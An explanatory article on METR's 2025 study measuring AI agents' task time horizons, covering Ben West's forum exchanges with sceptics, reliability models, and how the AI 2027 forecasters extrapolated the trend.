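# Ben West on what the time-horizon trend implies for AI timelines

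## The March 2025 forecast of month-long software tasks

On 19 March 2025, *METR*, a short post by Ben West (2025) on the EA Forum (the online forum of the effective altruism movement), proposed measuring AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files on a computer until it submits an answer. The length of the tasks that the best agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. If the trend continued, agents would be able to do "a large fraction of software tasks that currently take humans days or weeks" in less than ten years. Within a day or so, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called the result probably the most important single piece of evidence on AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level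 of ability.

West led the study with Thomas Kwa, their colleague David Rein told the podcast host Filan (2026) in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. West had earlier founded two companies that other firms later bought, according to his METR staff page, *Ben West*. He had also run the Centre for Effective Altruism as interim managing director, an appointment CEA announced in *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director* (2023). By late 2026 he described himself on the forum as formerly at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the non-profit that carried out the study.

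The forecast is METR's joint text. West's post links to METR's announcement, and the forecast's key sentence appears in almost the same words under the first figure of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper has 25 authors, with Kwa and West listed first as equal contributors. West's individual views have to come from his replies to commenters.

### How METR measures a time horizon

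METR wanted to explain why AI models of early 2025 beat most experts on exam-style questions yet could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. Its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, suggested that agents lacked the ability to string many steps together more than they lacked the knowledge for any one step. If so, the length of a task should predict whether an agent succeeds at it. METR's new contribution was the measurement. It credited two of the idea's precursors: Richard Ngo's proposal to grade AI by the time span over which it matches human experts, and a report by Ajeya Cotra that tied AI forecasts to task length.

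Kwa and colleagues assembled about 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, an existing METR collection, and covered software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. They lasted from one minute to around 30 hours. Seven more came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours each. The team wrote the other 66, which last between one second and 30 seconds. Picking out the shell script from four files, for example, takes a person three seconds. Among the longer tasks, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading back-test to run fast on a graphics chip takes eight hours.

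People with the right background then did the tasks while being timed. For HCAST these were outside professionals who knew their field but not the particular project, and METR paid them bonuses for finishing and for speed. The rated length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, and the researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that nobody completed. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the ratings for long tasks too short, because often fewer than half of the attempts at those tasks succeeded, and the people who finished were presumably the faster ones. The researchers pointed out that this would make the models look less capable than they are.

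Thirteen models, from GPT-2 of 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. The team scored every attempt as a success or a failure, with the pass mark set at human performance, and fitted this curve to each model's results:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{model}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\cdot \beta_{\text{model}}\big)$$

Here $t_{\text{task}}$ is the rated length of the task, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure finds two numbers for each model, $h$ and the slope $\beta$. The slope sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When a task's length is $h$, the two logarithms cancel, and the predicted chance of success is $\sigma(0)$, or one half. So $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length, in skilled-human working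 time, at which it should succeed half the time.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AI company Anthropic's newest model at the time, $h$ was 59 minutes. (The paper's abstract gives "around 50 minutes".) The team also estimated that the model should succeed four times in five on tasks of about 15 minutes, and putting that into the formula gives a slope very close to 1. With a slope of 1, the odds of success are $h/t$. They are even for a one-hour task, one to two for a two-hour task, and about one to eight for a task that takes a full working day. The 59 minutes refer to the time a human needs for the task, not the time the model takes. The figure doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person does in under an hour, since it fails at some five-minute tasks and manages some that take an expert half a day.

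Finally, the team plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by ordinary linear regression. The slope corresponds to a doubling time of 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 171 to 249 days. The line fits very well ($R^2$ of at least 0.96), and much better than a straight line through the raw horizons. The team chose not to try more flexible curves because there were only eleven data points. It conceded that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the data could not show when growth would level off.

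A single model's horizon is much less certain than the slope of the trend. In a later note on interpreting the measure, METR (2026) put the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. Much of that error is shared across models, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for one model tends to be easy for the others. Shared errors move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

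How far to trust the seven-month doubling time also depends on how the team arrived at it. An early version of the analysis, which used only HCAST and RE-Bench and only models from 2023 and 2024, gave a doubling time of about six months. Restricting it to 2024 models gave about three. Kwa and colleagues judged this too unstable to extrapolate from, so they wrote the very short tasks to extend the trend back to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fail at anything longer than a minute. The six-year trend had a doubling time of 212 days, close to the earlier estimate of 191. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both estimates include the recent models and so aren't independent. The early end of the trend also rests on one-step questions, some of them multiple choice, which are very different from the software projects at the other end.

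### From one hour to a work-month

METR takes a month of work to be 167 hours, roughly what one person works in a month. Going from one hour to 167 takes

$$\log_2 167 \approx 7.4$$

doublings. At seven months each that is 52 months, which from early 2025 leads to the middle of 2029.

The forecast date then depends on the assumed doubling time of seven months. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, had a time horizon of 6.4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes less than a year later. That is 3.2 doublings, one every three and a half to four months. At four months each, the 7.4 doublings needed to reach a month-long horizon would take only 30 months, which would move the date up to the late summer of 2027. The table repeats this calculation for a range of doubling times, always starting from one hour in February 2025. The first and last rows use the ends of the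 range in which METR was "fairly confident", one to four doublings a year.

| Doubling time | Basis | Months needed | A work-month by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | four doublings a year | 22 | end of 2026 |
| 104 days | models of 2024 only | 25 | spring 2027 |
| 4 months | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rounded | 30 | late summer 2027 |
| 171 days | low end of the 95% interval | 41 | summer 2028 |
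| 7 months | six-year trend | 52 | mid-2029 |
| 249 days | high end of the 95% interval | 60 | early 2030 |
| 12 months | one doubling a year | 89 | mid-2032 |

METR's own dates are somewhat later than mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues work through one example by hand, starting from o1, an OpenAI model of December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. That horizon must double eight times to reach one month, which takes 4.8 years at a slightly slower 218 days per doubling and ends in the autumn of 2029. They also reran the extrapolation many times, resampling the tasks and the runs, adding noise to the human times, and varying the weight given to each group of similar tasks. This sensitivity analysis gives a range from late 2028 to early 2031.

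The simple sum and the fitted line give different dates because the sum starts from the newest model, while the regression line runs through the middle of all the points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 both lie above it. A crossing in late 2029 implies that the line was at about 35 minutes in February 2025, rather than the 59 minutes used in the sum, and this difference delays the crossing by about five months. Which starting point is better depends on why the newest models are above the line. If they are there by chance, the line is the better guide. If progress really sped up in 2024, the newest point is the right place to start, but a seven-month doubling time is then the wrong slope.

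METR found the speed-up hard to distinguish from noise, although it persisted under several changes of method. Fitting the line to the data from 2024 and 2025 alone brought the date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. That would move the central forecast from late 2029 to the spring of 2027, the same as the table's row for the 2024 models. METR wrote that there are reasons to think recent trends predict the future better than those from before 2024. However, the faster fit is based on very few models, and developers began to train models heavily for long sequences of actions in 2024. Kwa and colleagues allowed that this training might give a one-time gain, though they thought it would more likely than not raise the growth rate.

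Errors in the level matter much less than errors in the slope. If every horizon in the study is too high by a factor of ten, the trend needs 3.3 more doublings, which take 23 months, so METR says that a tenfold error moves the date by about two years. A twofold error moves it by seven months. Errors of that size are plausible, since one of the paper's checks, which gave the models partial credit, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to nearly two hours. But if the doubling time is twice as long, the o1 example slips by a further 4.8 years, to the middle of 2034. The best argument for forecasting from the trend is that the horizon grows so fast that measuring its level badly changes the date little, but this won't persuade someone who doubts that the growth will continue.

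The range from late 2028 to early 2031 accounts for noise and choices of method, but it assumes that the trend holds and that the tasks resemble real work, which is also disputed. Kwa and colleagues discussed what might change the trend but didn't estimate how large the effects would be. The computing power used to train leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and they expected limits on further growth to slow the trend somewhat, with better algorithms partly compensating. They also thought AI would probably take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time needed to reach a month. Finally, they observed that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if anyone ever builds one.

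### Three wordings of the forecast

METR stated its forecast in three ways, and they are not equally easy to get wrong.

The most cautious forecast, in West's post, is that in under a decade AI agents will be able to do a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks. If the trend continues, agents will reach a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, after 5.3 doublings, which would take a little over three years. The paper makes the same forecast but explicitly allows for a tenfold error in the measurements. Even with that error, agents would reach 40 hours within ten years as long as the doubling time stays under about 14 months, twice what METR measured. The hardest condition to meet is "a large fraction", because a one-week time horizon on METR's tasks would not by itself show that agents can do most week-long software work. The copy of the announcement in METR's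 newsletter gives the deadline as "under five years". That leaves much less room for error, since at the measured doubling time a tenfold error would push the 40-hour horizon just past the deadline.

METR's announcement concludes that if the six-year trend continues to the end of the decade, frontier AI systems will be able to carry out month-long projects on their own. This claim is conditional, so it would not have been wrong if growth had stalled in 2027. The fitted line does reach a month by about 2030, though with little time to spare. The claim also covers projects in general, which is a real stretch because almost all the evidence is about software. METR later found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, which is a lag of three to four years at seven months per doubling.

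The firmest date is in the abstract's prediction that, if the results generalize to real software work, AI systems will be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month "within 5 years". Five years from publication is March 2030, only a few months after the central estimate, and METR's own range extends into 2031. Reading "within" as "at the latest" therefore implies more confidence than the analysis supports. However, "many" is weaker than "a large fraction", and the abstract openly states the condition about real work.

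None of the three mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the sense of AI that could replace most workers. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, complained that many people had taken the study as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away, when it provided little evidence about AGI beyond some against the most aggressive forecasts. The forecast is narrower than a prediction of AGI, since an agent with a one-month horizon may still fail at half of month-long tasks. The study appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), with the word "Software" added to the title.

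## West's replies to sceptics about reliability, real work and a break in the trend

The forum user titotal raised the same worry about a 50% success rate the day after West posted the study. Another commenter had relayed the view that an AI able to do a month of coherent work would be close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. titotal doubted this, arguing that some part of any complex project needs reliable code, and that a chart in the paper seemed to show models reaching 80% success only on tasks of 30 seconds to a minute.

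West answered that this chart averaged over all the models. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times in five, was only about two doublings behind the 50% horizon, or roughly a year. He allowed that an extra year makes some difference, but said "you're still not getting to 10+ year timelines".

He was right about the chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80% are almost exactly two doublings apart, or 14 months. If its 80% horizon had been a minute or less, the gap would have been six or seven doublings, or three and a half to four years. In the revised paper, Kwa and colleagues put the gap at four- to six-fold, or 14 to 18 months. With that gap, the simple extrapolation from early 2025 puts month-long tasks in mid-2029 at 50% success and in the second half of 2030 at 80%.

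Turning a ratio of task lengths into a delay works only if both horizons grow equally fast. In the revised paper they double every 207 and 204 days, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR fits each model's success curve with just two parameters and the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. A model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails. Thomas Kwa, who explained this in METR's January 2026 note, called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought".

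West's reply also addressed only part of the objection. titotal had asked whether work that succeeds half the time is good enough for AI to improve itself. West answered with a date for an 80% success rate, which is still far too low for reliable code.

### Horizons at 99% reliability

A simple model by Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, extends the calculation to any success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is its half-life:

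$$p(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_p = T_{50}\cdot\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them can mean failing the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

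The table shows the consequences for a model with a one-hour horizon. The delays are based on a doubling time of seven months, and the last column adds them to a 50% date of mid-2029.

| Success rate | Longest task | Doublings behind | Delay | A work-month by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 1.6 | 11 months | spring 2030 |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.7 | 19 months | early 2031 |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 6.1 | 43 months | early 2033 |
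| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 9.4 | 66 months | end of 2034 |

West's "roughly a year" for 80% reliability agrees well with this. Even at 99.9%, the model predicts month-long tasks just under ten years after his comment.

Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. In the METR data, people already did better on long tasks than it allows: they succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 0.4% at twelve hours, but their actual rate there was still above 20%. Then Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, which has one more parameter:

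$$p(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}$$

With $k = 1$, this is Ord's original model. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found $k$ significantly below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower $\lambda$, so they failed less often throughout a task, but $k$ had hardly changed over the years. Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the result had convinced him his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong.

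A falling failure rate helps agents on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and hurts them on shorter ones. A stricter horizon lags the 50% horizon by Ord's original number of doublings divided by $k$. At $k = 0.6$, the 80% horizon is 2.7 doublings behind, or 19 months, which is somewhat worse than West's estimate. The 99% horizon is 10.2 doublings behind, or almost six years, which moves month-long tasks at 99% reliability to the spring of 2035. On this curve, requiring 99% reliability does lead to the ten-year timeline that West dismissed, though he was discussing only 80%.

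The data don't show which curve is correct. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long, a difference of 4.3 doublings, or two and a half years on the trend. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before looking at the data, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Kwa estimated that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, far more than METR has, with almost none of them faulty. If two tasks in a hundred were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

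A 99% success rate matters less when failures are easy to catch. Kwa accepts that tasks which are hard to check, or where reliability is critical, may need success rates above 98% before they are worth automating. Where a test suite can reject bad answers, an agent that succeeds half the time might simply try again. But retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians who reanalysed METR's data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they found that repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected from independent attempts. A 50% horizon therefore largely reflects a mix of tasks that a model can nearly always do and tasks that it nearly always fails. This supports titotal, since another attempt is unlikely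 to rescue a project stuck on a task of the second kind.

### Whether the trend breaks before it matters

David Mathers, another commenter, thought the reliability gap mattered for a different reason. The 80% horizon starts from shorter tasks, so it has to pass through a wider range of task lengths before it reaches those that would count as AGI. The wider that range, the more the tasks at the end differ from those at the start, and the more likely the trend is to break. For example, one-minute tasks are plausibly less like week-long projects than 15-minute tasks are.

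West restated this to check that he had understood it. If the 50% trend breaks at some task length, the 80% trend breaks at a shorter one, and perhaps only the first length is enough for catastrophic risk. Mathers agreed, adding that he was describing a possibility, not predicting it. If progress stopped with the 50% horizon at a 40-hour week, the 80% horizon would be stuck at about ten hours, and West's one-year delay would become permanent. West had calculated that delay by assuming that the trend continues, and Mathers was questioning that assumption.

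West conceded that the trend could break, but guessed that a break was more likely to make growth superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Kokotajlo also expected superexponential growth, partly because an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. That argument is about the end of the curve, so it doesn't rule out a plateau of several years at, say, week-long tasks.

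Nguyen and Fithian tested something close to Mathers's assumption. METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as the same step up in difficulty. They replaced this with a flexible function $f$, shared by all AIs, that converts human time into difficulty:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI $j$, and METR's version is the special case in which $f$ is a straight line. They fitted the general model to 228 tasks and 26 AIs, along with a fuller version that also estimates a separate difficulty for each task. Both predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, and most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

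The fitted function is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. The flat stretch probably doesn't explain the faster growth of 2023 and 2024, even though models were crossing it in those years. Nguyen and Fithian, who don't dispute the exponential growth, plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ directly, without converting them to human time, and the rescaled points almost coincided with METR's published horizons.

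The forecast depends on the part of $f$ that nobody has measured. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and a work-month is two and a half doublings longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks must stay on the straight line. If $f$ steepens there, horizons will stall even though models keep improving at the same rate, which is Mathers's scenario. If it flattens, horizons will grow faster and the trend will look superexponential, as West guessed. The evidence is also thin well below 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on LessWrong, counted only 14 tasks in the original suite between one and four hours, the range in which the best models made their progress in 2025.

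### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Mathers also asked whether a point on the chart means the model can do all tasks of that length, most of them, or some particular kind. West referred him to the paper's sections on interpretation and limitations. The evidence on this question is the METR team's joint work, and West added no argument of his own in the thread.

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in several ways. A program scores the answer, no other person or agent is involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues turned differences like these into 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors and counted how many applied to each of the longer tasks. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

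Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. For a model near its 50% horizon, that is like making the task 1.4 times as long, which is about half a doubling, or a little over three months of progress. If the effect continued beyond the scores METR tested, models would be able to complete a research paper one and a half to a little over three years later than tasks of the same length and average messiness. Kwa and colleagues warned that they had picked the factors partly because current models seemed to struggle with them, which probably exaggerates the effect.

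However, AI performance did not improve more slowly on messier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and the messier half. This is METR's best evidence that messiness delays the trend without flattening it, but even the messier tasks were fairly tidy.

The team also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests from large open-source projects. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with the 143 days that the revised paper gives for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Most of this difference may come from bad time estimates. SWE-bench's annotators had guessed how long each task would take an engineer who already had a few hours' familiarity with the code. When METR timed its contractors on four of the tasks labelled as under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26,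 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes where the analysis had assumed 4. Underestimating the time for easy tasks makes weak models look worse than they are and so steepens the trend. Claude 3 Opus, for example, had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. Multiplying the 50 seconds by the measured error gives about 7 minutes, close to METR's figure, though four timings are a very small sample. The replication supports exponential growth on real code. But SWE-bench Verified also includes only well-specified problems that a program can check, so it is weak evidence about messy work.

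A third test used five issues from one of METR's own code repositories, which its staff had to fix anyway. Maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. One issue, which needed simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. No AI agent managed it in about 30 attempts. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled newcomer an hour, and perhaps only 3 to 12 minutes for someone who knows the project.

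Taken at face value, that gap adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 29 months. This is surely too much for month-long tasks, because a newcomer may spend most of a short task learning the code, but that learning takes up a smaller share of a long one. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month target partly because new employees become useful around then, and they suggested that an AI with such a horizon could pick up context the way an employee does. If unfamiliarity only doubles the length of a month-long task, it adds one doubling, or seven months.

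The need for collaboration is harder to translate into a delay in timelines. Kwa pointed out in the January 2026 note that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Because none of the tasks involve a back-and-forth with a human, he thinks there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or do the entire job alone. He also cited SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success. Price ought to be a decent proxy for hours, and Kwa still doesn't know why it didn't predict success. He nonetheless stood by the slope of the trend and the extrapolation to a month-long horizon in 2030, but added that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can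 take over.

### Moore's law and "Barnes' law"

West returned to the trend on 6 April 2025, in a comment on Yarrow (2025), *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, which argued that AGI would not even be imminent by then. Yarrow's reasons included surveys of experts, the stock market, AI's small effect on productivity, and models' failures on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. West addressed only the claim that progress did not look like "a fast exponential trend, faster than Moore's law". He replied that Moore's law is about one doubling every two years, while "Barnes' law" is about four in the same period. "Barnes' law" is the time-horizon trend, presumably named after Elizabeth Barnes, one of the METR paper's authors, and the four is rounded up from 3.4 doublings.

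Starting from one hour in early 2025, the time horizon would still be less than six hours by January 2030 if it grew at the speed of Moore's law. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 380 hours, more than two work-months.

titotal objected that most experts would call the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which the graph doesn't capture. West asked which benchmarks showed growth slower than Moore's law. Yarrow offered ARC-AGI-2, where every GPT model up to GPT-4.5 had scored zero and only the newest reasoning models scored anything, still under 5%. That is what exponential or superexponential growth looks like, West answered on 8 April: from o1's 0.8% to o3's 4% in about a year is roughly two doublings, four times the speed of Moore's law. He called forecasting from so few points "a cursed endeavor", and claimed only that they could not rule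 out fast growth.

They can't establish it either. Any rise from nearly zero is fast in percentage terms. Yarrow's example was that going from one sandwich today to two tomorrow is growth far faster than Moore's law. But Yarrow admitted not having thought the comparison through, and changed the claim to say that progress was too slow for an intelligence explosion within about five years. So West won the argument on the narrow question of speed.

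Yarrow's better objection was that benchmarks for language models measure narrow skills. The rating of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, probably also rose faster than Moore's law between 2014 and 2017, and nobody took that for progress towards AGI. The comparison is a little unfair to METR, whose tasks are far more varied than a single board game, but a doubling time doesn't measure how general the growing skill is. West's last reply, on 9 April, didn't address this objection. He observed that nearly everyone already agrees that AGI by 2030 would need growth faster than Moore's law, and encouraged Yarrow to argue that such growth is unlikely. Yarrow answered the next day with a general warning against extrapolation, citing *The Economist*, which in 2006 had jokingly projected a 14-blade razor by 2010.

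Yarrow remained sceptical despite the trend and the exchange. In November, writing as Bouchard (2025), Yarrow put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* was also sceptical, arguing that extrapolating trends doesn't justify timelines shorter than 2030, but its author added a note in 2026 saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

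West gave no date for AGI in either thread, and he doesn't seem to have published one elsewhere. His remark about ten years was about how much delay a stricter success rate would add, and he gave no year for his guess that growth would become superexponential.

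## How AI 2027 and other forecasters used the trend

Unlike West, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland tried to calculate a date for AGI. In April 2025, a few weeks after the METR study, they and several co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. They did not derive it from METR's graph. Kokotajlo says they had formed their views and mostly finished writing before the graph came out. He remembers feeling slightly relieved when he saw it. His median date for AGI had moved from 2027 when the writing began to 2028, mostly for reasons other than the graph.

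The timelines forecast that accompanied the scenario does use the graph. One of its two methods extends METR's trend to the point where AI becomes a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The predicted date depends heavily on whether the trend stays exponential, as METR assumed, or becomes superexponential, as Kokotajlo had argued in March.

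### Kokotajlo's case for superexponential growth

In his comment on METR's study, Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less calendar time than the one before. He and Lifland had done a quick calculation in which this led to AGI in 2028.

Kokotajlo gave two arguments. Suppose an AI can do tasks that take a professional ten years, with almost perfect reliability. On an exponential trend, it would need four more doublings, or about two more years of progress, before it could do 160-year tasks. He found this absurd. He thought that at some point an AI must jump to doing tasks of any length as well as people do.

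His other argument was that if AIs pick up skills at a steady rate, their time horizons should grow faster and faster. An AI that can do tasks only up to some length must lack some skill that longer tasks require. People have only a finite number of skills that AIs lack, and most of those already matter for fairly short tasks. Going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks takes few new skills compared with going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks.

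In reply to the first argument, one commenter pointed out that METR's practice of timing only successful attempts becomes strange for very long tasks. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed, so people can't generally do it in seven years. If people usually fail at ten-year tasks, an AI that succeeds at half of them may already be an AGI, and the trend could reach that point while staying exponential. Another commenter doubted the second argument's assumption of a steady rate of learning, because training data is much scarcer for long tasks.

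The consequences of Kokotajlo's 10% are easy to work out. If the first doubling takes $T_1$, then $n$ doublings take

$$t_n = T_1\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 10\,T_1\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

Solving for $n$ gives the horizon at time $t$, starting from $H_0$:

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{10\,T_1}\right)^{-6.6}$$

As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into a period of $10\,T_1$, and the horizon has no upper limit at the end of it. If the horizon is one hour in March 2025 and the first doubling takes seven months, agents reach a work-month after 38 months, in May 2028, and an unbounded horizon after 70 months, in January 2031. If the first doubling takes four months, they reach a work-month in January 2027 and an unbounded horizon in July 2028, which fits the year Kokotajlo gave.

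The table shows what happens if the 10% is wrong. All times are in months from March 2025.

| Each doubling takes | Work-month, first doubling 7 months | Unbounded, first doubling 7 months | Work-month, first doubling 4 months | Unbounded, first doubling 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same time | 52 | never | 30 | never |
| 5% less | 44 | 140 | 25 | 80 |
| 10% less | 38 | 70 | 22 | 40 |
| 20% less | 28 | 35 | 16 | 20 |

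One of METR's authors basically agreed with Kokotajlo, but explained that the team had thought such a forecast too speculative for an academic paper. Choosing whether each doubling should be 10% or 20% shorter than the last depends heavily on prior beliefs, and the paper's dates of 2027 and 2029–2030 for month-long tasks already roughly covered the team's uncertainty. That is a good reason to leave the forecast out of a paper about month-long tasks, because with a seven-month first doubling, the choice between 10% and 20% changes the date for those tasks by only ten months. But it changes the date for an unbounded horizon by almost three years, so anyone who uses the trend to forecast AGI has to choose a number.

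### The April 2025 timelines forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) chose 10% in *Timelines Forecast*. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's six-year trend and the faster growth since 2024. Nikola Jurkovic was a part-time intern at METR at the time.

The forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland guessed that an AI would have to complete real projects that take the best engineers six months. Because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its contractors are slower than insiders, he raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic required a month and a half, partly because METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

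Measured in working hours, going from 15 minutes to ten years requires 16.3 doublings, and going from 15 minutes to a month and a half requires about ten doublings. The next table shows how long those doublings take on each of the three curves Lifland and Jurkovic considered, and the probability each forecaster gave that curve.

| Each doubling takes | Lifland's probability | Months to 10 years | Jurkovic's probability | Months to 1.5 months |
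|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 45% | 37 | 40% | 29 |
| the same time | 45% | 73 | 50% | 45 |
| 10% more time | 10% | 168 | 10% | 71 |

They then added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted one because companies have better models in-house than they have released. (Their definition is demanding: with 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 agents per human engineer, each 30 times as fast as its best one.)

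The last adjustment was for AI that speeds up AI research. They attributed half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and assumed that AI assistance would speed up only the algorithmic half. In Lifland's version, this half ran about 1.1 times as fast as without AI in early 2025 and would run 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder arrived. This growing speedup makes even the "exponential" case superexponential in calendar time. With Lifland's central values, it roughly halves the time until a superhuman coder arrives, which would then be mid-2028 in the exponential case and late 2026 in the superexponential one.

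Thousands of simulations with varied inputs gave Lifland a median of August 2027. He put more weight on the second method, which starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench and then adds time for each remaining difference from real work. He allowed 18 months for reaching month-long tasks, three for handling large codebases, and six for working from a vague description without ready-made tests. This method's median was December 2028. After considering everything else, Lifland settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028, while three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch said 2033. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of these medians, although 2027 was one of the most likely single years in every model.

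When a reader objected that METR's trend contradicted these dates, Lifland answered that METR's extrapolation leaves out AI-assisted research and possible superexponential growth. He said people at METR agreed with him that their paper was not meant to be a full timelines model, though they did not necessarily endorse his results.

### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal, the sceptic who had argued with West about reliability, is a computational physicist and went through the forecast's code. In June 2025 titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected above all to the superexponential curve. Its date for an unbounded horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, and not at all on how capable AI is today. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the likeliest date for a superhuman coder was still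 the middle of 2026. Yet the forecast treated the 10% as certain.

titotal also showed how little the data say about the shape of the curve. Two curves with three adjustable parameters each fitted METR's points almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other was then at a few months. This is a serious problem for the forecast, since it means the authors' reasons for choosing a curve have to do nearly all the work.

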